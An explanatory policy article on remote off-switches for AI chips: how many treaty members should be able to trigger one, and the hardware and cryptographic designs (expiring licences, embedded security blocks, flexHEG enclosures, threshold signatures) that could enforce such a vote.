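# Remote off-switches for AI chips and how many states should be able to trigger them

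## The proposal: an off-switch that a minority of states can trigger

A remote off-switch for AI chips would let an authorised party stop the processors behind advanced AI without physical access to them. No group of states has one. A few plans for international AI governance include one because it would let outsiders halt a dangerous project without bombing the building it runs in. Any such plan must specify how many states have to agree to trigger the switch. A unanimity rule would let a government veto the shutdown of its own project, while letting any one state act alone would give each a means of blackmailing its rivals. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give the power to a minority of member states, with thirty percent as an illustrative threshold.

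### Why the chips

An AI chip is a processor designed for training or running AI models. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one problem. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Specialists call the processing power used for training and running models "compute", and they measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses.

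*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. An H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses for its count. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the limit, while ten thousand would need about 28 hours. The draft therefore leaves clusters of up to sixteen chips alone and requires monitoring of anything larger.

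Compute is easier to regulate than algorithms and data, the other two ingredients of advanced AI, according to a policy brief for the G7 countries from IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs. Algorithms and data are hard to track, whereas outsiders can detect and count compute, few firms make it, and whoever holds it can physically deny it to others. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a set of international institutions that rely on these properties. They include an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement that would make access to the best chips conditional on accepting oversight.

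This control over AI development weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three every year. If that continued for three years, sixteen chips would do the work of about 430 today, and monitoring focused on big data centres would miss smaller sites that could do the same work. They therefore propose restricting research on algorithms as well, which they describe as unfortunate and necessary. An off-switch has the same problem, since it stops only as much capability as the chips it reaches can produce.

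Export controls keep new chips out of a country, and inspections reveal what the chips already there are doing. Neither can stop a government that already has chips and openly carries on with a prohibited project, but an off-switch could. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own plan, whose methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. For those, they fall back on diplomacy, sanctions and eventually other means of disrupting the project. Sanctions take time, and a prohibited run that takes 28 hours may not leave enough. Military force is quick but could start a war. A working off-switch would also be quick, would injure nobody directly, and would leave the chips intact for a later restart.

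The off-switch would still need to be used alongside older tools, because states have to know that a project is dangerous before voting to stop it, and someone has to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote methods would be enough on their own. They write that the techniques are at an early stage, and that an owner whose chips nobody can locate could decline to install the firmware, the built-in software through which a control would probably operate.

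### From sabotage to a shared switch

The shared switch grew out of a harsher idea, a form of deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper assumes that AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task would let the state that owned it dominate every other state. It argues that rivals would foresee this and would rather wreck the project than be dominated, and that data centres are easy to wreck. States therefore spy on one another's projects and warn that they will respond to any bid for dominance, starting with cyberattacks and escalating to missiles if those fail. Each government holds back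 because it expects this response.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) defends the argument against its critics. It proposes that a state would threaten to sabotage a project that it perceives as an imminent threat to its survival, whether or not anyone else agrees. Such plans also assume, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* spells out, that there is some level of progress that outsiders can observe and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans. An off-switch depends on the same assumption, because a shutdown order stops very little if it arrives after a developer has finished training the model and copied it elsewhere.

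*Superintelligence Strategy* introduces the joint off-switch in a single parenthesis, in a passage on how to keep deterrence stable. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say there how many states must agree to trigger the switch. A state with the means can decide on sabotage by itself, but a jointly held switch can't be used until its holders settle on that number.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

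The 2026 proposal would create an institution based on the idea in the parenthesis. It has one author and no government backing, and the author is uncertain whether the overall approach would be a net benefit.

The proposal centres on an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Member states would move most of the compute used for frontier AI (the most capable systems) into a few secure, closely monitored sites, where the organisation would develop safe AI on behalf of all members. The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, to which France, West Germany and four neighbours handed control of their heavy industry in 1951. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could act quickly and with considerable independence. Members would use the organisation's AI systems for approved purposes, under monitoring, and would regain control of more compute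 as the situation settled.

An organisation with that much compute could discipline its members by restricting their access to models and compute. A state would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor violation and to all advanced models for a more serious one. In the gravest cases, the organisation would also reduce the state's access to compute. The share of members that must agree would rise with the severity of the sanction, from a small share for mild measures to a broad consensus for harsh ones.

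All of this works only on compute that the organisation controls. Losing access would not affect a state that breaks away and keeps the hardware on its own soil. The organisation might also fall under the control of one faction or break its own rules. The proposal therefore adds a second layer of enforcement that member states control directly, without going through the organisation. Its main instrument is a collective off-switch, which would let a large enough minority of members shut down the chips remotely. The proposal puts that minority at "around thirty percent".

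The author gives two reasons for a number of about that size. It is low enough that no coalition of states can shield a dangerous project, whether its members collude to vote against intervention or just decline, one after another, to vote for it. It is also high enough that no single state or handful of states can abuse the mechanism by ordering a shutdown for their own advantage. The author sees a further benefit in giving small countries a real power to intervene, since under deterrence by sabotage only states with cyber forces and missiles have that power.

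The threshold is tentative, and the author says it could be higher, possibly even above fifty percent. That is a large concession, because triggering the switch would then take a majority, and states that want to protect a project could do so without a majority of their own. The proposal's fixed aim is to balance two dangers, and the number is a guess at where the balance lies.

The guess also seems at odds with the organisation's own graduated sanctions, under which harsher measures require wider agreement. Switching off a country's AI chips is surely as harsh as any of those sanctions, yet it needs fewer than a third of the members. The best case for the difference is that the two powers have different purposes. A strong central body governs through sanctions, and a demanding voting rule protects members from that body. The off-switch is a brake, and the author wants states that the body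 has ignored to be able to use it easily. Similarly, a sufficiently large minority could impose a pause on AI development that the organisation itself opposed. This argument does not settle whether an off-switch that so few states can trigger would be safe when those states are also competitors.

In extreme cases, a state with the means could attack a data centre without a vote. The author treats this as the final check on the organisation if someone captures it, and wants the sites placed in remote areas so that a strike would harm few people. A working off-switch makes such a strike unnecessary, but the threat of one remains if a state has found a way to disable the switch.

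The published summary of the strategy covers the collective switch in a few sentences and leaves out much of the design. It does not specify whether each member has one vote, whether the accused state may vote on its own case, what standard of evidence applies, or who may turn the chips back on.

### Counting the votes

Suppose each member has one vote. Let *n* be the number of members and *m* the trigger threshold, the number of votes needed to order a shutdown. The order fails if at most *m* − 1 members support it, so the smallest coalition that can shield a project has *n* − *m* + 1 members. With 40 members and a threshold of thirty percent, *m* is 12, and 29 members must withhold their support to shield a project. If the state that runs the project has a vote and withholds its support, it needs 28 other members to do the same.

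The smallest coalition that can order an abusive shutdown has *m* members, since the switch responds to votes and not to motives. Add the two numbers and the total is always *n* + 1. Every state added to the threshold makes abuse harder by one vote and shielding easier by one vote, and no choice of threshold improves both. For a body of 40 the choices look like this:

| Rule | States needed to order a shutdown | Refusals needed to block it |
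|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 1 | 40 |
| Thirty percent | 12 | 29 |
| Simple majority | 21 | 20 |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 14 |
| Unanimity | 40 | 1 |

Anything other than a vote in favour counts as a refusal, so abstaining, staying away and asking for more time all have the same effect as voting no. This is why the author worries about states that decline to act as well as states that conspire. A rule based only on the votes cast would remove some of that protection, because absent states would be left out.

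The assurance that a handful of states can't abuse the switch depends on how many states have joined. The author suggests that a first coalition for joint AI development could be as small as the three Benelux countries, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In a coalition that size, any one member would meet the thirty percent threshold. In a coalition of ten, it would take three members, which most people would call a handful. A treaty might therefore do better to set a minimum number of states alongside the percentage.

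The count also depends on the chips running until enough states order them to stop. Engineers could instead build chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission. States could then turn the chips off by refusing permission, so a project would need states to actively support it, not just refrain from ordering a stop.

### Where other drafts put the decision

Among people who have tried to draft an AI treaty, some would let one state act alone and others would require all states to agree. MAIM would let one state act alone, as would part of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's twelfth article allows any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military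 attack. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, outside emergencies, must follow milder steps such as sanctions. The acting state publishes its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A council reviews the action only afterwards, to decide whether it was justified.

That council decides by majority. Its fifteen members include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto. A majority can approve a surprise inspection. Once the council has found a violation, it can require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. If the majority is of all fifteen, it takes eight votes to pass a decision and eight refusals to block one. But the draft also requires two-thirds of the council, or ten members, to be present for a vote. So six members can shield a project by staying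 away, which is easier than finding eight refusals. The same formula, applied to the quorum, gives the six (15 − 10 + 1 = 6).

Some halts under this draft do not require a vote of states. An international agency monitors the permitted training runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. Where the agency cannot verify what chips are doing, their owner must power them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This shutdown depends on the consent of the country where the chips are located. If that country refuses, the agency has no remote switch, and it is left to the council, or to any state ready to use force, to respond.

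Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and takes every proactive decision by consensus. Each member may also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The head of that body may tighten the limits on training at once when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either country can end it by withholding approval. They argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power in AI and keeps the agreement flexible, because few parties have to consent to a change. The council may admit more members later, and each would add another veto because decisions require consensus.

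Deadlock does less damage in these drafts than the count alone suggests, because both prohibit large training runs from the outset, so no vote is needed to make a run of 10^25 FLOP illegal. The *Tentative Draft* even requires the approval of two-thirds of the council to exempt a larger run. But a blocking coalition can still obstruct the response to a state that ignores the ban, which is the case the off-switch is meant for.

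With only two members, the threshold must be either one or two. If it is one, each power can switch off the other's chips at will, and if it is two, each can protect itself by refusing. A minority trigger like the one proposed in 2026 assumes that many more states have joined and that the two with the most AI chips have agreed to let the others outvote them.

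## How a chip can be switched off from a distance

Once enough states have voted for a shutdown, the off-switch has to work even if the chips' owner objects. That owner may be a government that intends to keep using the chips, with the data centre on its own soil and its own engineers running the network. This rules out the most obvious design, a chip that stops when it receives a command to stop, because the owner could block the command.

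### Why silence has to mean off

An owner can disconnect a data centre from the internet and shield it from outside signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip under those conditions, especially if its location is unknown. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that a permission that expires is the only reliable basis for a remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

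A chip can be built to run only while it has an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of work. The authority that issues the licences can switch the chip off by no longer issuing them. An owner who blocks the authority's messages also causes a shutdown, because the chip needs the licences they carry. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed.

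The drawback is that a chip with a valid licence keeps running until it has used the licence up, so a longer licence means a slower shutdown. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day. If the authority stopped issuing licences just after a renewal, ten thousand H100s would have twelve hours left, enough for about 43 percent of a 28-hour run that reaches the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. With three-day licences, they could finish two such runs and half of another.

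### Thousands of small locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded design spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the surface of a new chip. Each block performs some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing a packet of data left or right according to the first bit of its address. The block performs it only while it has a usage allowance, and it gets that allowance in these steps:

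1. When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, 128 bits long, for one-time use. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce. Other circuitry on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its private key, a secret number that it keeps away from the chip. The result is a licence valid for that nonce and no other.
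4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The manufacturer wires this key into the circuit itself, so nobody can change it later.
5. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, and each operation then uses up one unit.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. The chip can no longer compute correctly until the block receives a new licence.

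The nonce keeps an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips had ten thousand blocks each, and every block needed a new licence twice a day, they would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce would match any of the nonces in those licences at about one in 10^25.

Most of the circuitry in a block checks the signature. A compact circuit for this has about 9,000 gates, the basic units of digital logic. At four transistors per gate, the whole block comes to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie gives that figure as a share of the chip's area, although it comes from counting transistors and not from a finished layout.

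The figure of 40,000 transistors may be too low. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty hardware mechanisms, University of Chester computer scientist Ansari (2026) judges it a tight budget once designers add protection against tampering. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection requires area, power and design effort. Even if every block had to be ten times larger, the total would be about 5 percent of the chip, which would be a real cost to the manufacturer but would hardly rule the design out.

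Defenders in computer security usually have to stop every attack, because one success is enough for the attacker. Petrie wants thousands of independent blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the operations they control. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on the same chip, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock everything.

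### Licences for chips already in use

The embedded design does not cover chips that already exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier described a simpler version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number, and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

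The firmware checks that the regulator's signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then records the serial number and starts counting down. When the count reaches zero, it halts the chip and looks for another licence.

For this to work, the chip must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, reject older versions, and have some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 meets these conditions. He estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment possible within a year. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre also thinks that current chips have the hardware for a first version.

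Memory may limit how often a chip can be relicensed. Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of unused bits in which to record old licences permanently. If each licence used one bit, a hundred bits would allow one licence every eighteen days over a five-year life, which is far too infrequent to interrupt a run that takes 28 hours. The chip could instead send the regulator a new random request each time it needs permission, much as the embedded blocks do. It would then need no record of old licences, but it couldn't start until the regulator answered.

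Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes withholding new licences until the chip has supplied signed evidence that it has used the old ones. Without a rule like this, a government that expected a vote against it could build up a stock of licences by running its chips less for a few weeks.

The larger difficulty is getting the firmware onto the chips. A manufacturer can install it on new ones at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making the warranty or future purchases conditional on it. Those incentives might persuade a company that plans to buy more chips, but they would have much less effect on a government that has enough chips for the project it wants to finish.

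*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends this kind of firmware as a supplement to export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Partial coverage is useful against smuggling because every disabled chip helps, but an off-switch for a large project needs closer to complete coverage. If ten percent of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s escaped the control, the owner would still have ten thousand, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in just over a day.

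### Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing system as consisting of a licence, a meter and some way of throttling the chip. The throttle could stop the chip completely, restrict a single function, such as transfers to memory, or reduce the chip's overall capacity. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a scheme called offline licensing. Ansari reports that under this scheme a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires.

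A fallback makes a mistaken shutdown less drastic, and 1 percent of a small owner's computing power is close to nothing, but the fallback is less reassuring for large sites. At that speed, ten thousand H100s would take about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, plenty of time for inspectors or diplomats to act. But O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 such chips. A cluster of that size would need less than twelve days at 1 percent. A treaty that adopted the fallback would have to set its speed with the biggest clusters in mind, or accept that it would only delay them.

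RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, through which customers paid to unlock features already present in Intel's server processors. Intel seems to have dropped the product. It archived the supporting code in November 2025 after complaints that customers were paying twice for the same circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*. The product showed that a manufacturer can sell a processor with some functions locked and unlock them later by licence. It is weaker evidence that such locks are secure, because a government trying to finish a prohibited training run would try harder to break them than a customer trying to avoid a fee.

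### A second processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues propose more elaborate hardware, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor". This processor would have access to all data and instructions going in or out, so it could check claims about what the chip had been doing and, if its firmware included rules, block operations that broke them.

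One possible rule would require the chip to have a current operating licence for any use, making the system a remote off-switch. A narrower rule could require licences only for very large training runs. The designers also consider a "baseline ruleset", a short list of things the chip may always do, such as working in a small cluster or running a model that authorities have approved as safe. Under the baseline, if an authority withdrew a licence, a hospital could keep using an approved model while the development of new models stopped. But the baseline would be hard to tighten later, because owners would have little reason to install an update that removed permissions.

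FlexHEG could also help when a developer has copied a trained model elsewhere before the shutdown, which a simple off-switch does not address. The guarantee processor could encrypt the model so that it runs only on other approved devices, which the switch could also disable. The encryption rule would have to be in force before training begins.

If sensors detect tampering with the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and can be set to blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Withholding a licence therefore leaves the chip intact, and a later licence can bring it back into use.

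The physical engineering is ambitious. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that four devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification standard for cryptographic hardware, as of April 2025. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell them. Engineers would have to adapt the enclosures of these cryptographic processors to AI chips, which have a different shape and give off far more heat. Petrie and Aarne want the additions to raise the cost of a data centre by no more than 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, or about 5 percent where regulation requires them.

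Ansari sees a trade-off between flexHEG and the embedded blocks. A single sealed enclosure is easier to harden than ten thousand exposed circuits, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if everything passed through a guarantee processor.

Retrofitting would be faster than redesigning the chip. A network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the data centre network, already handles much of the relevant data, and in some systems the operator can replace it with another company's version. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a replacement could act as the guarantee processor. But an owner could more easily separate an added component from the chip than one built into the same piece of silicon.

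### Cutting the power

A circuit breaker is simpler than all of this. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the technological readiness of data-centre controls "High", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. This category includes limits on connections between chips as well as kill-switches. They rate mechanisms inside the chip "Low", their grade for interventions without functional prototypes.

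A power cut stops any chip, old or new, at once, but it requires control of the building or its electricity supply. A foreign authority could install a breaker that it operates remotely, but an owner who has decided to break the agreement can wire around it or bring in generators. Inspectors on site can report this but can't prevent it. A power cut is therefore reliable while the host government cooperates, or when the site is under international control, as the frontier data centres would be under the 2026 proposal.

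Cloud companies can already cut off a customer's access to chips remotely by suspending the customer's account, a method Ansari rates as currently deployable. Suspension does not affect an owner who runs the hardware directly.

Power cuts and licences would work well together. Petrie's embedded blocks lose their whole allowance when the chip loses power, so even a brief power cut would cancel the rest of the last licence. The firmware version also loses the unused part of the current licence, although an owner with saved licences could load another. An authority with some control over the electricity could therefore issue long licences for the owner's convenience and still stop the chips quickly in an emergency.

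### Stopping one cluster and leaving the rest

A treaty body would normally want to stop one project without affecting anybody else. Firmware licences would allow this, because each licence is for a single chip. The body would refuse licences for the chips in the offending data centre and renew all the others.

To do that, the authority must know which chips are in which data centre. A register compiled at the factory would help, but owners can move chips. One way to check is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

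Location checks can also serve as an off-switch. If a chip works only when it can confirm with servers that it is in a permitted place, whoever runs those servers can disable it by not replying. Petrie and colleagues think this could be abused. They suggest that chips could send their messages anonymously, or accept replies from servers run by several states.

The embedded design is less selective in its main form. A random number does not identify the chip that produced it, so the authority would have to rely on the owner's word about where a licence was going. One of Petrie's variants builds each nonce from a permanent block number and a counter. He proposes it because random number generators are difficult to verify, but the authority could also use it to identify the block requesting a licence. Petrie also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, which would let an authority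 stop one batch, though that batch could be spread across many countries.

FlexHEG devices can prove their identity, so an authority could refuse a licence to one device or one owner. A general rule, however, would apply to every device with the same ruleset. A rule that blocked training above some limit would stop that training everywhere, including in the states that had voted for the rule. Members might want this in a general emergency, but such a rule is poorly suited to acting against one government.

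### How close the designs are to use

Ansari sorts the mechanisms into "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". "Near-term" means the remaining work is engineering, not basic research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings come from a review of work published up to 2026, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

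| Design | Chips it can control | Smallest target | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences | Existing and new chips that have the update | One chip | Near-term with commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand states |
| Embedded security blocks | New chips | One chip if blocks have identities, otherwise a batch | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | New chips, or existing ones with added parts | One device | Requires R&D |
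| Power cut at the site | Any chip on the site | Part of a building | High, according to Barnett and colleagues |
| Suspension of a cloud account | Rented chips | One customer | Currently deployable |

Ansari rates the engineering of remote disablement as "requires R&D" and its politics as "speculative", because many states would object to anyone holding that power. Spreading the power among several governments might soften the objection, but deciding how many of them must sign a licence is as much a voting problem as a hardware one.

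These ratings seem to conflict with Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready in a year. Much of the difference arises because Ansari and Petrie have different adversaries in mind. Within a year, a manufacturer might produce a lock that makes stolen or smuggled chips much less useful. A lock that holds against a government that has the chips would be harder to build, and Petrie accepts that the firmware version is open to physical attack. Ansari's rating is therefore more relevant to an off-switch aimed at states.

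Hardware changes would take years to matter even after the research was finished. Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the mechanisms, and another four years for them to become widespread. A different calculation by Petrie and Aarne gives a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. A company that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034.

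Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for the years up to 2030 and might keep using them long afterwards. By their own figures, redesigned chips could not meet that date, and only firmware and added components might have met it.

Some pieces of the technology exist. Petrie and Aarne describe a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, which could help an inspector work out what kind of computation the chip is running. Nvidia also offers confidential computing, a commercial feature that keeps a customer's data secret from the machine's operator. In 2025 it did not yet cover workloads spread over several AI chips, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation in which it does, with encrypted links between the chips and a signed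 report of the software loaded at launch.

A licensing authority could use reports like these to confirm that chips were running the right firmware before renewing their licences. But Nvidia built the feature to protect customers from the operator, and it does not restrict what the operator does with the chips. Turning it into an off-switch would mean adding a licence requirement and defending the whole system against the owner.

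### Chips beyond the reach of the switch

Manufacturers still produce chips without any of these mechanisms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of such chips grows with every year of delay. Petrie and Aarne assume in their estimates that old chips stop mattering at the frontier once newer and faster ones greatly outnumber them. This depends on the total supply of compute continuing to grow rapidly. If growth slows, the old chips stay important for longer, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. Better algorithms would have a similar effect.

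A state that can make advanced chips can also join the agreement and then leave it gradually by resuming production of chips without the off-switch, which doesn't require breaking into any device. Petrie and colleagues concede that even their strongest version could not bind such a state permanently. An agreement would have to include inspections of chip factories, and inspectors would probably need to take some chips apart to compare them with the approved design.

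As of 2023, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced chips, and TSMC dominated production. While this lasts, the governments that host those companies could impose an off-switch on nearly all new AI chips. Ansari warns that it may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own production. Estimates of China's progress range from several generations behind to near parity with recent Western designs. Developing and spreading the off-switch hardware would take about as long as manufacturing may remain this concentrated, so those governments could lose the ability to impose it by the time it is ready.

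Skilled attackers have broken secure hardware before, and a state that holds the chips would have more time and better equipment than most. Ansari concludes that it would be enough to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to ensure that a state's tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find, so designers should not aim for chips that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspections work in roughly the same way. This approach suits a treaty whose members have time to respond to a violation, but it works less well when a prohibited run takes a day.

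### Outages, faults and lost keys

A deadman's switch also stops chips when nobody has decided to stop them. If the connection to the authority fails for longer than the licence lasts, every chip that depends on that connection shuts down. Petrie suggests licences that last days, which would leave time to restore the connection, use a satellite link, or carry the requests and licences by hand on storage devices. But longer licences also let a dangerous project keep running for longer after the authority refuses to renew them. No system based on expiring licences can both shut chips down quickly and tolerate long outages, unless the authority can also cut the power.

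A chip's allowance starts at zero when it powers on, so a data centre that loses electricity for a minute needs new licences for every chip before it can resume work. After a regional blackout, thousands of sites could need new licences at once.

Some operators isolate their data centres from outside networks to protect their models. They might object to the embedded design because it would require them to send out a batch of random-looking numbers at every renewal. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes. For ten thousand blocks with 128-bit nonces, it would be 160 kilobytes per chip, which is still small, but the operator would have to trust that the numbers did not contain secrets.

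Faulty blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie's design is strong because the chip needs its blocks to compute correctly, but this also makes each block a possible point of failure. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, a chip with ten thousand blocks would have about a one percent chance of a failure that year. A cluster of ten thousand such chips would have around a hundred failures a year. Petrie expects manufacturers to manage the risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. A design error would be more serious than random faults because every chip of that model would have it.

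The private keys are the most sensitive part of the system. A thief who obtained them could issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch would no longer work on any chip that accepted those keys. Petrie recommends storing them in specialised hardware and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use them. If every copy of the private keys were destroyed or lost, nobody could renew a licence. With the public keys wired into the circuit, the authority could not issue replacement keys for chips already in service, so those chips would stop permanently when their last licences expired. Backups in several countries would guard against this.

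## How a voting threshold becomes a rule that chips obey

The chips described so far check a signature but do not count votes, so they can enforce a treaty's voting rule only if nobody can produce a valid signature until enough states have agreed. Cryptographers have known for decades how to arrange this. Expiring licences complicate the vote because states sign to keep chips running and vote for a shutdown by not signing.

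### Splitting a key among states

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Shamir's solution uses algebra instead of ordinary padlocks, which would require 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any two holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each holder one point on it, such as (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola. In general, requiring *k* holders takes a curve of degree *k* − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after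 division by a large prime, which makes every possible key equally likely to anyone with fewer than *k* points.

The number *k* is the signature threshold. Some parties can hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives each executive one, each vice-president two and the president three. A treaty could give some states more weight in the same way.

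Shamir's company has to reassemble the key inside a signing machine for each cheque, and someone who had corrupted the machine could copy the key. Threshold signatures remove that risk. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a 2024 specification by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, describes one method. The design is published but is not an official internet standard. Each participating holder generates secret random numbers for one-time use and publishes values that commit the holder to them. A coordinator then sends the holders the message and everyone's commitments. Each holder uses its share of the key to compute a piece of the signature, and the coordinator adds the pieces together, without anyone seeing the whole key at any stage.

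The finished signature looks exactly like one from a single signer, so a chip needs only one public key to check it. If the treaty requires 29 signatures, that threshold is set by how the states divide the private key and isn't stored on the chip. This suits Petrie's small security blocks, but their main design uses a different signature algorithm, so engineers would have to change the circuit or find a threshold method that works with that algorithm. Neither algorithm would withstand a large quantum computer.

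Because the chip stores one public key and checks one signature, a government can't confirm the voting rule by taking a chip apart. If one party created the key and handed out the shares, that party may have kept a copy and could issue licences alone. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. The signature also doesn't show who took part, so members would need a separate record of how each state voted. The chip could instead store 40 public keys and check 29 separate signatures, which would make the votes visible but would take more circuitry and tie the chip to a fixed list of members.

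The shares fix an absolute number of signatures, so the percentage of states needed to block a licence changes when new members join. If forty states hold shares and 29 must sign, 12 refusals, or 30 percent, block a licence. If ten more states then receive shares of the same key, 29 signatures are still enough, so blocking takes 22 refusals, or 44 percent of the members. To keep the trigger at 30 percent, the fifty members would need a threshold of 36 and a new set of shares. Shamir shows that a group can replace its shares without changing the key, which matters if the public key is wired into the chips. But the old shares still work with one another. If 29 of the original members secretly kept theirs, they could go on issuing licences under the old rule.

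### When refusing to sign means "off"

If a body has forty member states and any twelve may switch chips off, a signed "off" command would need twelve signatures. But the chips' owner could stop the command from reaching them, so the designs rely on licences instead. To give any twelve states the same power over licences, the treaty must require 29 signatures on each licence, because twelve refusals would leave only 28 states to sign.

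The two versions give the same result as long as every member takes part. But if ten states wanted a shutdown, 25 opposed it and five didn't respond, an "off" command would fail, two signatures short. A licence would also fail, with only 25 of the 29 signatures it needs, and the chips would stop even though only a quarter of the members had asked for that. With a licence, an absent state, a lost key share or a broken connection has the same effect as a vote for shutdown, and a lost share has that effect at every renewal until the members replace it.

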